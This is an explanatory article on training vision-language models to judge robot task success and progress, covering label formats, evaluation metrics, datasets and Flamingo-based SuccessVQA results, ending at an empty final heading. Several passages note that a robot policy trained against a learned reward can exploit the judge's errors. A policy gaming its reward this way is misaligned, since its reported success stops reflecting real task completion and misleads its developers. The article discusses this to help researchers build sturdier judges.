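# Fine-tuning vision-language models on human labels to judge robot success and progress

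## What is a robot success detector, and why fine-tune a vision-language model for the job?

A robot success detector is a model that takes a task instruction and a recording of a robot's attempt, and returns yes if the robot did what the instruction asked and no if it didn't. Suppose a small tabletop arm is told to put a brown toy monkey on a yellow towel, and a camera films it as it reaches, grips, lifts and lets go. The monkey may land on the towel, half on it, or beside it, or it may stay exactly where it started. The arm may move in nearly the same way each time, so the detector has to judge the attempt by where the monkey ends up in the recording.

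In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on this task with reinforcement learning, in which the robot makes an attempt, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to raise that number. In one version of the experiment, a person supplied the reward, giving 1 for a success and 0 for anything else. A training run took 6,000 control steps and each attempt took at most 70, so the person had to judge at least 85 attempts to train the robot on one task in one place.

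Each such attempt, with its instruction and recording, is an *episode*. The *policy* is the controller that turns camera images into movements, and an episode in which it drives the arm is a *policy rollout*. In a *demonstration*, a person drives the arm by remote control, normally to show the task done correctly, so demonstrations nearly always succeed. Rollouts of a beginner policy mostly fail.

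*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) identifies four uses for these verdicts in current robotics work: supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, filtering out failures before a policy learns to imitate the remaining data, comparing two policies by how often each succeeds, and triggering a retry. The harm from a mistake depends on the use. If the judge wrongly reports success, a filter keeps one bad example among many, while a retry loop leaves the task unfinished. The same mistake can do more damage in reinforcement learning, because the policy changes to collect more success verdicts. If a useless movement reliably earns them, the policy can learn that movement. *FailBench* notes that people treat the verdict as ground truth in all four uses and seldom test the judge thoroughly first.

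### Rules and single-task classifiers

The older way to judge success is to write a rule for each task. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a typical one in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods. It combines the distance from an object to its target with a condition such as the bowl resting on the plate with the gripper open. This is easy in a simulator, because the program already has the position of every object. A real robot usually has only its cameras, so the rule first needs software to find the monkey and the towel in the images. Somebody then has to decide whether a monkey half on the towel counts as success. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) point to both difficulties in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*. Little of the work carries over to the next task, since a rule about towels doesn't help with drawers.

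A learned classifier uses examples instead of the rule. The system in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) used a classifier to distinguish images of the finished task from other images. During training, it asked a person whether selected images showed success, so the user didn't have to collect a full set of failure images in advance. The new labels also made it harder for the policy to exploit the classifier by reaching unfinished states that it classified as finished.

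Even so, somebody has to supply labels for every task, and a classifier trained in only one setting can be fragile. Du and colleagues tested six such classifiers, one for each gear-handling task. The classifier for inserting a large gear scored 99.1% with the usual camera but 50.9% with a camera at the back of the basket, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### What pretraining might add

A vision-language model (VLM) is pretrained on images or video with text, takes both as input, and produces text. It is appealing as a judge partly because it takes the instruction as input, so one model can in principle judge any task that a person can phrase. Pretraining may also have taught it much of what it needs to judge success, such as what towels and toy animals look like and what people mean by "on top of". Du and colleagues hypothesized that a detector trained on lifting a rubber duck would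 still work when the instruction mentions a toy duck, or when someone moves the camera. Lee and colleagues caution that general ability with images and text does not guarantee the precision that reinforcement learning requires.

The first attempts skipped robot training altogether, and many of them used CLIP, a 2021 model that produces no text. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers and a sentence into another list of the same length, and its training pushes the two lists to point in similar directions when the sentence fits the image. If $f(o)$ is the list for the camera image $o$ and $g(l)$ the list for the instruction $l$, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

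$$r = \frac{f(o)\cdot g(l)}{\lVert f(o)\rVert\,\lVert g(l)\rVert}$$

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), simulated agents learned most of the tasks tried from this similarity score alone, and larger CLIP models worked better. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) turns the score into a yes or no by comparing the image with several possible goals at once, converting the similarities into probabilities, and returning yes if the instructed goal's probability exceeds a threshold. The method is still used because it is fast. In *Reward-Zero* (2026), CLIP took about 5 milliseconds per frame, while a VLM that writes a caption took about 2 seconds.

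Similarity measures how well a picture fits a sentence, and a picture of a monkey next to a towel fits "monkey on a towel" rather well. The score summarises the whole image, so the few pixels that separate success from a near miss barely change it. *Reward-Zero* reports a small test that hints at this weakness. The similarity score got 13 of 18 forward steps right, which was still slightly better than the captioning approach.

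VLMs that produce text did not do well at first either. Du and colleagues found that Flamingo, a DeepMind model, scored close to chance in a simulated household until they trained it further. They attributed the low scores to how little the household resembled Flamingo's pretraining data. On videos of people doing chores, Flamingo scored 50% with no examples in the prompt and 52% with four.

The natural response was fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model, called the *base model*, further on a smaller, specific dataset, here robot episodes with human labels. This changes all or some of the model's weights and produces a *tuned judge*. The hope is that the base model already recognises the monkey and the towel, and that it will learn from the labels how people distinguish a finished task from an almost finished one.

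The benefit of fine-tuning is less clear than it was in 2023, because general-purpose models have improved a great deal. Lee and colleagues report that, on their own benchmark, their tuned models made smaller errors than the base models. Navasardyan and colleagues drew on fourteen public sources and found the reverse for all five tuned detectors they could compare with a base model.

### Success, progress and preference

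Judges differ in what they return. A success detector returns yes or no, sometimes with a probability. A progress estimator returns a *progress score*, a grade for how far the attempt got. Lee and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means no progress toward the goal and 5 means the final state meets every requirement. An attempt that leaves the monkey overhanging the edge of the towel might get a 4 on that scale and a no from a success detector. A preference judge picks the better of two attempts but doesn't determine whether either succeeded.

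Some models do all of this at once. Robometer, one of the systems in Liang and colleagues' survey, returns a progress value, a success value and a preference from a single network. Any judge becomes a *reward model* when a robot learns by trying to increase the judge's output. How good the judge has to be also depends on how it is used. Liang and colleagues point out that choosing the best of several candidates only requires the judge to rank them correctly, while a policy trained against the score can learn to exploit its errors.

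All these judges work from a recording. Some failure monitors instead use the policy's internal activations. They can raise an alarm before anything visibly goes wrong, but engineers must refit them for each policy. A judge that needs only video and an instruction can in principle work for any robot, which is why its accuracy on unfamiliar robots matters so much.

### The recordings

Four public datasets recur in this work. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 existing datasets into more than a million episodes from 22 embodiments. An *embodiment* is the physical robot, with its arm or arms, gripper and usual camera arrangement. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) collected 76,000 successful demonstrations in 564 scenes, all on one standard setup built around a Franka arm, and also released about 16,000 episodes that the collectors had marked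 as unsuccessful. *BridgeData V2* (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023) used the WidowX, the low-cost arm from the monkey task, for 50,365 demonstrations and 9,731 episodes from a scripted policy that often fails. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) gathered policy rollouts instead. Evaluators at seven universities ran pairs of policies on DROID robots without knowing which policy was which, gave each rollout a progress score from 0 to 100, and recorded which policy they preferred and why.

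Most of this material is meant for teaching robots by imitation, so it largely shows people doing tasks correctly. This is a problem for training a judge, which also needs *negative examples*, those whose correct label is failure or incomplete. RoboArena is much smaller than the other three, but its failures occurred naturally and people scored them.

### Reading the scores

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the human label, is misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. For example, a judge that always answers yes is useless, but its accuracy is 90% on a set of 90 successes and 10 failures. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracy on true successes and the accuracy on true failures. For this judge, those are 100% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin flip.

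*OSCAR* (2026), a paper about a model that generates video of robot attempts, compares a prompted VLM's judgements with human labels on 50 successful and 50 failed RoboArena episodes. The VLM recognised 66% of the successes and 90% of the failures, giving it a balanced accuracy of 78%. Suppose it judged 1,000 rollouts at the same rates, from a policy that succeeds 5% of the time, as Lee and colleagues' policy did on the monkey task before training. It would pass 33 of the 50 successes and wrongly pass 95 of the 950 failures. About three quarters of the rollouts it passed would be failures, although its balanced accuracy would still be 78%.

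Many judges return a probability, which counts as a yes if it is above a chosen cut-off. *AUROC* doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, and random scoring gives 0.5. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four success-failure pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. A judge with a high AUROC can still do badly at a particular cut-off. If the successes score 0.4 and 0.3 and the failures score 0.2 and 0.1, AUROC is a perfect 1.0, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the judge rejects everything and its balanced accuracy is 50%.

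*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) presents a recent tuned success detector and reports both measures, along with one for *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated judge scores episodes at 0.8, about eight in ten of them should be successes. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

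For progress scores the usual measure is *mean absolute error* (MAE), the average distance between the predicted score $\hat r_i$ and the true score $r_i$ over $N$ episodes:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert \hat r_i - r_i\rvert$$

If the true scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the judge returns 4, 3 and 3, the errors are 1, 0 and 2, and the MAE is 1. Lower is better. On a 1-to-5 scale with all five scores equally common, a judge that always returns 3 gets an MAE of 1.2 without looking at the video, so a useful judge needs an MAE below 1.2.

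### Three meanings of "new"

Claims that a judge generalises depend on what was new in the test. The instruction may be new, either because it rephrases a familiar request or because it asks for a task absent from training. The scene or camera angle may be new, with the same robot doing a familiar task in another room, from another angle or among extra objects. The robot may also be new, with a different arm and gripper in the images.

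Papers even differ on what counts as one task. Khazatsky and colleagues count distinct verbs, which gives DROID 86 tasks. Walke and colleagues treat moving a fork and moving a bowl as two tasks that use the same skill. O'Neill and colleagues report 160,266 tasks.

Test sets mix these kinds of novelty in different proportions. Lee and colleagues split each data source by task description, so a test episode has a new instruction but may well come from a robot and laboratory seen in training. In one of Chen's test sets, 80 of 268 episodes come from two tasks left out of the robot-specific training, and the other 188 show tasks from that training in new recording sessions. Another of his test sets uses laboratories and robots that were absent from that training. The arm, camera and room can all change together in this set, so a drop in accuracy cannot be attributed to any one of them.

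## What do people label when they judge a robot's attempt?

A tuned judge learns what counts as success from its labels, and its test score measures only how well it agrees with labels of the same kind. People label attempts in several formats, and the same recording can be a plain failure in one and a near success in another. For example, suppose someone tells a robot to put a mug in the sink. The robot lifts the mug and carries it to the sink but lets go slightly too early, and the mug comes to rest on the rim.

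### Success or failure

The simplest label is one verdict on the whole episode. If the task was to put a mug in the sink and the mug isn't there at the end, the label is failure. Such labels are quick to give. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a benchmark in which one operator supervised three low-cost robot setups at once, the operator spent roughly 10 seconds of active time per rollout on resetting the objects and scoring combined. This time was estimated afterwards rather than measured.

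The verdict gives the model very little information. An attempt that never touches the mug gets the same label as the one that ends on the rim, and the label doesn't show that in the second attempt the grasp was fine and the release was early. The model has to work out from many episodes which part of the recording matters.

A yes-or-no label also needs a rule about when the task must be complete. Chen counts an attempt as a success only if the instruction is complete at the end of it, so a dropped object means failure. In Du and colleagues' simulated household, some tasks describe an action, such as hitting a candle with a pillow, and an episode counts as a success if the action happens at any point. A robot that puts the mug in the sink and then takes it out again fails under Chen's rule but passes under Du and colleagues' rule.

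ArmnetBench adds a middle grade. An attempt is "successful" if it achieves the goal cleanly, "suboptimal" if it achieves it with a poor finish, and a "failure" otherwise. A mug left on the rim of the sink is still a failure, but a mug lying on its side in the sink might be suboptimal. Operators seldom used the middle grade. In *Rollout then Recycle*, a note on the full data release, Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026) count 106 suboptimal rollouts out of 3,118, all on four of the twelve tasks, and call the labels effectively binary.

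On those four tasks, the grade can matter a lot. When robots had to insert a tool into a toolbox, 54 of 300 rollouts were clean successes and 43 were suboptimal, so the success rate is 18% if suboptimal rollouts count as failures and 32% if they count as successes. One of the released formats includes a reward of 1 for a clean success and 0 for everything else, so training on it teaches the model that a badly inserted tool is the same as a missed one.

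### The moment of success

Du and colleagues also had raters mark the first frame in which the task was done. Raters have to search the video for this frame instead of checking how the video ends, but the model gets examples from before and after success in the same recording. Because the objects, lighting and camera are the same in both, the model can more easily learn what completion looks like.

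The attempt that leaves the mug on the rim has no frame where success begins. In a successful attempt, the choice of frame is still partly arbitrary, because success could begin when the mug drops below the rim, when it touches the bottom or when the gripper opens. Du and colleagues take the median of the frames that raters chose, leaving out raters who saw no success. If three raters pick frames 110, 118 and 160, the label is frame 118.

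Labeling every frame with a reward records more information than marking a single success frame. For the gear-handling tasks, annotators gave a positive reward to each frame in which the task was solved and zero to the rest, so the reward returned to zero if the robot inserted a gear and then knocked it out. They labeled each episode six times, once for each gear task. This took more work, but it made each recording an example for all six tasks. Labeled this way, the mug episode would get zeros throughout for "put the mug in the sink" and positive rewards for "lift the mug" while the mug is in the air.

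Ending recordings at the moment of success can also reveal their labels. Selvaraj and colleagues cut successful and suboptimal recordings at completion, while failures ran until the operator stopped them. A model trained on the raw files could learn that a long recording with an idle arm at the end is a failure, without looking at the objects. They advise training on clipped or length-matched recordings.

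### Partial progress

RoboArena's 0-to-100 scale defines only its two ends, and each evaluator decides what the scores in between mean. One person might give the mug on the rim an 80 and another a 60, but either score separates it from a mug that never left the counter.

The 1-to-5 scale of Lee and colleagues comes with a written rubric, which applies only to the final state:

- **1:** Nothing relevant to the instruction has changed.
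- **2:** There is a small change in the right direction, well short of the goal.
- **3:** There is good progress, but the result misses a major requirement or more than one requirement.
- **4:** The result is in the right area and fits the intent, with one minor requirement missing.
- **5:** The result meets every requirement.

The hardest scores to tell apart are 3 and 4. Lee and colleagues treat a missed requirement as minor if the right object is in the right relation to its target and only a side condition fails, such as when the object's orientation is slightly off or the gripper is still holding it. If the instruction is to put a mug in the sink and the mug ends up on the edge, the main spatial relation is wrong, so the score should be 3, although a labeller who thinks the edge is close enough could defend a 4.

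Progress is hardest to define when a robot makes some and then undoes it. In a second hypothetical attempt, the robot carries the mug over the sink, then returns it to its starting place on the counter. The table compares the two attempts, using 80 as an illustrative score for getting the mug as far as the sink.

| Label | Mug dropped on the rim | Mug carried back to the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of the episode | failure | failure |
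| First frame of success | none | none |
| Success reward on every frame | 0 throughout | 0 throughout |
| Three grades | failure | failure |
| RoboArena progress | 80 | 80 |
| 1-to-5 rubric | 3 | 1 |

The two progress scales disagree because Atreya and colleagues define RoboArena's score by the maximum progress during the attempt, while Lee and colleagues' rubric covers only how the attempt ends. Both rules are reasonable, but combining them can produce inconsistent labels. Lee and colleagues convert RoboArena's scores to their 1-to-5 scale for training, but the converted scores still measure maximum progress. An attempt that moves a mug to the sink and back could therefore enter the data with a high score, even though it would get a 1 under the rubric.

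Robometer, a reward model trained on about a million episodes, has the same problem. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) define an episode's progress label as its progress at the end, but they use RoboArena's scores as labels without adjusting them. The size of the resulting error depends on how many rollouts end with less progress than they had reached earlier, which can't be determined from a single score per rollout.

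A progress score on every frame would capture the reversal, since the scores would rise and then fall. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues argue that such labels are expensive and ill-defined for failed attempts. It isn't obvious how many points the robot should lose when it starts carrying the mug away from the sink. If the mug falls on the floor, out of reach, the robot is worse off than when it started, but a scale that begins at 0 has no lower score to assign.

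### Comparing two attempts

People can avoid these numbers by saying which of two attempts was better, but the model then learns only how attempts rank. An evaluator can prefer the mug on the rim to a mug that never moved without deciding whether the first attempt deserves a 60 or an 80. Each label requires two recordings, and in RoboArena it also requires two robot runs from closely matched starting positions.

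Comparisons can reveal differences that scores miss. Atreya and colleagues found that evaluators regularly gave two rollouts the same progress score but still clearly preferred one, for example because the robot moved more swiftly or confidently. Such preferences are useful for ranking policies but complicate training a success detector. RoboArena lets evaluators choose their own criteria, so a preference can reflect style as well as completion. Of the two mug attempts, one evaluator might prefer the rim attempt because it came closer to the goal, while another might prefer the counter attempt because nothing could have broken.

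The written reasons that RoboArena collects may also make the preferences more reliable. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) has people compare videos of simulated robots and lets them declare a tie. It also requires written reasons, to keep evaluators attentive, and reports that this made their annotations more accurate. However, evaluators have to do extra writing for every pair.

Some comparisons need no annotator. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues pair a demonstration with a failed attempt at the same task and mark the demonstration as better. A failed attempt such as the mug on the rim can then help train a model without anyone scoring its progress.

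### The label that comes with a demonstration

A demonstration arrives with an implicit label of success, at no extra cost to an annotator. Lee and colleagues give every demonstration from Open X-Embodiment a 5. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues go further and derive a progress value for every frame by assuming that progress rises steadily:

$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

Here $t$ is the frame's position in the sequence and $T$ is the number of frames. By this formula, the mug task is 50% complete five seconds into a 10-second demonstration, even if the gripper has only just reached the mug. The formula also assumes that the recording ends when the task ends. In some datasets the operator kept recording for several frames after finishing, so the Robometer team checked ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended.

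The formula doesn't work for failed episodes, because it would give the mug on the rim a final progress of 100%. Robometer therefore has no progress target for failed episodes that nobody has scored, and learns from them through comparisons.

### Which format works best as a reward?

Lee and colleagues compared three formats in Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They used three of the tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can, and fitting a square nut over a peg. They fine-tuned a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL, to predict one of three labels from a video of the full episode:

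- success or failure, as 1 or 0
- progress as any number from 0 to 1
- the same progress sorted into five bins.

They then used each model's output as the reward for further training a policy that had already learned from demonstrations, repeating each run with three random seeds. The policy improved nearly as fast with either progress format as with the simulator's own success signal, but much more slowly with the learned success-or-failure reward.

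The simulator's own signal was also binary, so a yes-or-no reward works well when it is correct; the problem was with the learned version. Lee and colleagues conclude that a useful progress reward is easier to learn than a useful success reward. One plausible reason is that a small error in a progress score still leaves most attempts in roughly the right order, while an error in a binary reward scores a failure as a full success or the reverse.

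All the labels in this experiment came from the simulator, which computes progress from the cube's position by the same rule every time. The result therefore supports progress labels of a quality that human scorers may not reach. Five bins did about as well as a continuous score, so Lee and colleagues chose five bins for their real-robot data, reasoning that people can apply them more consistently. That is a sensible guess, but an experiment with simulator labels can't test it.

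### Disagreement and ambiguous episodes

People don't always agree even on success or failure. In the simulated household, Du and colleagues put human balanced accuracy at about 88% and attribute the shortfall to disagreement between raters. A model that scores 88% there does about as well as a person. When raters disagreed, the majority decided the label, so the model is trained on the same label whether the vote was unanimous or two to one.

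It is unclear how far that figure applies to real robots, because the real-robot datasets mostly have one opinion per attempt. Each ArmnetBench label is a single operator's judgement, which Selvaraj and colleagues list as a limitation. In RoboArena, one evaluator scores both rollouts in a comparison. Neither dataset can show how often a second person would have disagreed.

Lee and colleagues had one person check each example in their test set. The reviewer saw the proposed score and a written justification from GPT-5 mini, the OpenAI model that had already approved the score, and could accept or reject the example. This is faster than scoring from scratch, but the justification may sway the reviewer. The team removed rejected examples instead of correcting their scores, so the remaining examples are probably easier to agree on than robot attempts in general.

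In Chen's study, one person labelled 200 videos from public robot datasets, one video per dataset, and found 65 of them too ambiguous to judge. Chen published those 65 but calculated accuracy only on the other 135. He didn't measure agreement between labellers, and a second person might have set aside different videos.

An episode can be ambiguous because the recording doesn't show the outcome, for instance when the gripper hides the mug in the last frame. A second camera may fix that. It won't help if people can see the mug on the rim of the sink but disagree about whether that counts as "in the sink". Resolving that disagreement takes a clearer instruction or a written rule.

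ArmnetBench's labels came from an operator on site, and someone standing next to the robot can often see what the camera missed. A label may therefore be correct even though the video doesn't show the evidence for it. A model trained on such an episode has to give a confident answer that the images don't support, so it may learn to guess from the arm's movement or the task's usual success rate.

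## Can success detection be trained as question answering?

A vision-language model can already answer written questions about images, so one way to train a success detector is to rewrite each human label as a question with a yes or no answer. Du and colleagues at DeepMind did this in 2023 and called the format SuccessVQA, where VQA stands for visual question answering. Each training example has a short video clip, a question such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?", and the answer. The trained detectors did well on familiar tasks, even when the camera moved, but were only slightly better than guessing on new tasks.

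The format needs only video and a phrase describing the task, so the same procedure can be used in very different settings. Du and colleagues tried it in a simulated household, on a real robot arm that handles gears, and on first-person videos of people doing everyday activities. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Flamingo for each setting, so no single model covered all three.

They also expected a judge to transfer to new situations more easily than a policy, because a judge only has to recognise the result and can ignore details, such as the angle of the gripper, that a policy must get right to grasp an object.

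### From a labelled episode to training examples

Du and colleagues start with the raters' majority verdict and the point of success, which is the median of the frames that raters marked as first showing success. They then cut the episode into non-overlapping clips of 211 frames. Each clip lasts about seven seconds at 30 frames per second, and keeping one frame per second leaves 8 frames. They chose this length to match Flamingo's pretraining video, which Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, describe as 8-frame clips sampled once per second.

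The question comes from a template, "Did the robot/agent/person successfully {task}?", with the instruction filled in. The answer is yes if the clip ends in a success frame and no otherwise.

For example, an episode of 844 frames makes exactly four clips. If two raters mark success, at frames 500 and 560, and a third says the attempt failed, the majority vote is success, and the median of the two marked frames puts the point of success at frame 530. The table assumes that sampling starts with the first frame of each clip.

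| Clip | Frames | Sampled frames after the point of success | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–211 | 0 of 8 | no |
| 2 | 212–422 | 0 of 8 | no |
| 3 | 423–633 | 4 of 8 | yes |
| 4 | 634–844 | 8 of 8 | yes |

Any point of success between frames 423 and 633 gives the same four answers, so a disagreement of a second or two between raters changes a label only near the edge of a clip. The vote on the outcome matters much more than the exact frame, because all four answers would be no if one of the two raters had called the attempt a failure.

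Clip 4 is labeled a success because every frame after the point of success counts as successful. This label fits if the task was to put a cactus beside a sofa, since the cactus is still there. It fits less well if the task was to hit a candle with a pillow, because the hit happened in clip 3 and clip 4 may show only the agent standing around afterwards. For tasks of this kind, the model is therefore trained on some answers that the images don't support.

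The gear tasks needed a stricter rule because the robot can undo a task after solving it. A clip gets a yes only if the task is solved throughout, or is solved once and stays solved. If the gear goes on, comes off and goes on again within seven seconds, the answer is no, even though the clip ends with the gear in place.

### Which parts of Flamingo changed

Du and colleagues used the smallest Flamingo, with about 3 billion weights. Its vision encoder turns each frame into a grid of numbers, and the Perceiver Resampler condenses the grids from all the frames into 64 vectors. Cross-attention layers then pass this visual information into a language model, which produces the answer.

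The fine-tuning updated the vision encoder, the resampler and the cross-attention layers, and left the language model's own layers frozen. The updated parts hold about 1.8 billion of the model's 3.2 billion weights, by Alayrac and colleagues' counts. Flamingo's original training on images and text updated fewer weights because it also froze the vision encoder.

Freezing the language layers may help the model handle new instructions. Those layers keep what they learned about the word "square" from ordinary text, even if no fine-tuning question mentions a square. But the visual layers still have to supply accurate information about what is square in the video, and fine-tuning has adapted them to the training tasks.

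### From clip verdicts to an episode verdict

Most attempts last longer than seven seconds, so Du and colleagues had to combine the model's answers on separate clips into one verdict. They used different rules for the household and gear tasks.

In the household setting, an episode counts as a success if the model answers yes for any of its clips. This suits tasks defined by an action, because the action may be visible in only one clip. In the worked example, a yes on clip 3 alone is enough. A yes on clip 1 alone would also give the right verdict for the episode, but only by luck, because the correct answer for that clip is no.

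False alarms also add up under this rule. Suppose a model answers yes on 5% of the clips where the correct answer is no, and its errors are independent. The probability that it judges a failed episode of four clips a success is then $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%.

For the gear tasks, an episode counts as a success only if the model answers no for the first clip and yes for the last, regardless of its answers in between. Requiring a no for the first clip rules out episodes in which the gear was on its peg from the start. These episodes are probably common, because annotators labelled every recording for all six gear tasks. A recording of someone inserting the small gear may show the large gear in place throughout, and it shouldn't count as a successful insertion of the large gear.

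Under this rule, a model that answers every clip correctly still gets the episode wrong if the robot finishes the task within the first seven seconds, because the correct answer for the opening clip is then already yes.

### Results in the simulated household

The household, which Du and colleagues call the playroom, is a 3D environment with toys, furniture and several rooms. People created its tasks in pairs, with one person making up instructions such as "bring me the book from the living room" and the other carrying them out. Trained software agents later attempted the same instructions, and people judged the recordings.

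Judging the agents took human raters a lot of work. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) describe a test suite of 160 scenarios with ten attempts at each, or 1,600 recordings per agent. They had evaluated more than 500 agents and were already exploring models that could replace the human raters. An automatic judge that worked only on the existing scenarios would still be useful to them, as long as it could handle agents that behave in new ways.

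Their instructions to raters don't perfectly fit the any-clip rule. A rater placed one marker on each video, at the first success or the first failure, and an agent that failed before it succeeded was marked as a failure. If an agent touches the wrong candle and then the right one, a rater who follows the instructions marks a failure, and the clip that shows the correct touch is labeled "no".

The labels also contain ordinary mistakes. Abramson and colleagues reviewed 100 recordings of human players that raters had marked as failures. In 11 of them the player had succeeded, and in another 15 the rater had been too strict about what counted as completion.

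Du and colleagues trained on 546,887 episodes of the tasks that involve movement, which made 1,421,111 clips. They compared the tuned Flamingo with a model that other researchers had designed for this test suite. That model takes 32 frames from the whole episode, together with the text, and predicts whether the episode succeeded. It is also trained to tell whether an instruction belongs to the video or comes from another one.

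The table gives balanced accuracy over whole episodes.

| Model | New episodes, familiar tasks | New agents, familiar tasks | New agents, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built model | 80.6% | 85.4% | 49.9% |
| Tuned Flamingo | 83.4% | 85.0% | 59.3% |
| Flamingo before tuning | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On familiar tasks, the tuned Flamingo is about as good as the purpose-built model and not far below the 88% that human raters reach. Both models also handle new agents well, so a laboratory could plausibly keep using the same model on familiar tasks as its agents improve.

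New tasks are much harder. The test used objects, actions and descriptions absent from training, such as arranging things in a square when training had only arcs and triangles. The purpose-built model fell to chance. The tuned Flamingo did better, but its margin over chance shrank from 35 points to about 9. At 59.3%, it gets roughly four verdicts in ten wrong if successes and failures are equally common. The test also used new agents, but they made no difference on familiar tasks, so the drop almost certainly comes from the new tasks.

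Du and colleagues hypothesize that the remaining advantage comes from Flamingo's language model and its pretraining on web data. This fits the models' designs, since the purpose-built model learned its word representations during its own training and couldn't learn words missing from the training instructions. However, the models also differ in architecture, size and how they process the video, and the experiment can't separate these causes. Training Flamingo's architecture from scratch on the same clips would have been a more direct test.

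### Results on the gear tasks

The real-robot experiment used a Panda arm and a camera on a basket. Its six tasks were to insert or remove a small, medium or large gear. *RoboCat* (2023), from the same laboratory, appears to describe the same equipment. Its gears fit onto the three pegs of a base with a tolerance of 1 mm, and the base can slide around in the basket. A properly inserted gear may therefore look very similar to one resting on top of its peg.

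People controlled the arm for 101,789 demonstrations. Du and colleagues fine-tuned one model to judge success on all six tasks. They compared it with six single-task classifiers that the robotics team had built on ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. These classify one frame at a time, and an episode counts as a success if the first frame is classified as failure and the last as success.

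Each cell gives the balanced accuracy of the purpose-built classifier, then that of the tuned Flamingo.

| Task | Usual conditions | Back camera | Extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert small gear | 98.0% / 96.0% | 78.0% / 91.0% | 88.8% / 96.1% |
| Insert medium gear | 98.4% / 94.4% | 53.1% / 89.8% | 85.0% / 95.6% |
| Insert large gear | 99.1% / 95.0% | 50.9% / 89.7% | 71.8% / 90.6% |
| Remove small gear | 97.3% / 82.1% | 85.8% / 76.7% | 93.6% / 82.4% |
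| Remove medium gear | 98.7% / 83.4% | 53.8% / 75.9% | 93.8% / 83.6% |
| Remove large gear | 98.4% / 87.2% | 72.8% / 79.4% | 92.4% / 84.7% |

Under the usual conditions, the purpose-built classifiers outperform Du and colleagues' model on every task, by 2 to 4 points for insertion and 11 to 15 points for removal. The researchers had expected the classifiers to do better here, since each was designed for these conditions.

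Those scores aren't a clean measure of accuracy on unseen attempts, because the test set for the usual conditions includes all the training episodes. Only 2,076 episodes were held out, while the test covered 50,000 to 60,000 episodes per task, so at most about 4% of it was new to the models. Either model could have done well partly by memorising. Memorising probably doesn't fully explain Flamingo's scores, since versions trained on only 100 to 200 episodes per task, and so tested almost entirely on new ones, still scored well above chance.

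The tuned Flamingo may have done so much worse on removal for several reasons. Du and colleagues suspect the data, which had five times as many examples of insertion as of removal. Removal is also insertion in reverse, so a single model that favours one may lose accuracy on the other. The six separate classifiers didn't have that trade-off. The rule for combining clips may also have contributed. If the arm often pulls a gear off in less than seven seconds, the rule would reject those episodes however well Flamingo judged the clips. The classifiers would be unaffected because they check only the first frame. Scores on individual clips for each task would help to tell these explanations apart.

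The back-camera test is the best evidence for the tuned judge. The tuned Flamingo and the purpose-built classifiers had all trained only on the front camera. When the view changed, the classifiers lost between 11 and 48 percentage points, and three of them fell close to chance. Flamingo lost between 4 and 8 points and beat the classifiers on five of the six tasks. It averaged about 84% across the tasks, and the classifiers averaged about 66%.

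The results with extra objects are more mixed. Du and colleagues added two pegs and a board to the basket and kept the original camera. The tuned Flamingo lost under 5 points at worst, while the classifiers lost between 4 and 27 points from higher starting scores. The classifiers still scored higher on all three removal tasks, and the tuned Flamingo scored higher on all three insertion tasks. Their averages were nearly the same, at about 89% and 88%. The tuned Flamingo was therefore more stable but not clearly more accurate, and a laboratory that never moves its camera might reasonably prefer the classifiers.

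Du and colleagues again credit Flamingo's varied pretraining for its stability. The classifiers also had some pretraining, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and their training included artificially altered images. But they are small networks, and a larger image model trained without text might also have worked with the back camera. The experiment supports using a large pretrained model to detect success, but it doesn't show that language helped.

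### Results on videos of people

The last setting uses *Ego4D* (2021), a collection of videos that people recorded with wearable cameras during everyday activities. The videos had no success labels, but annotators had written short narrations such as "C rolls the dough" and marked three frames around each change in an object: one before the change, one at the "point of no return" where it starts, and one after it is complete.

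Du and colleagues treated the point of no return as the moment of success and used the frames before the earliest marker as negative examples. They used Flamingo without fine-tuning to turn each narration into a question, such as "Did the person successfully roll the dough?" Because a video contains many actions, they scored clips instead of whole episodes.

The tuned model reached 99% balanced accuracy on the training clips and 62% on clips from videos it hadn't seen. Untuned Flamingo had scored close to chance on these videos, so tuning helped. But the 37-point gap means that most of what the model learned about the training videos didn't help it on new ones. The 62% is close to the 59.3% for new tasks in the playroom. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because one is for clips and the other for episodes, but in both tests the model had to judge unfamiliar activities.

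This dataset also provides little evidence about whether a model could recognise many of a robot's failures. The people in the videos generally do what the narration describes, and the negative clips come from before they have done it, so the labels teach a model to tell whether an action has started yet. Robots often fail after starting, for example when the gripper closes next to the object or the object slips out on the way.

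### Gaps and follow-up work

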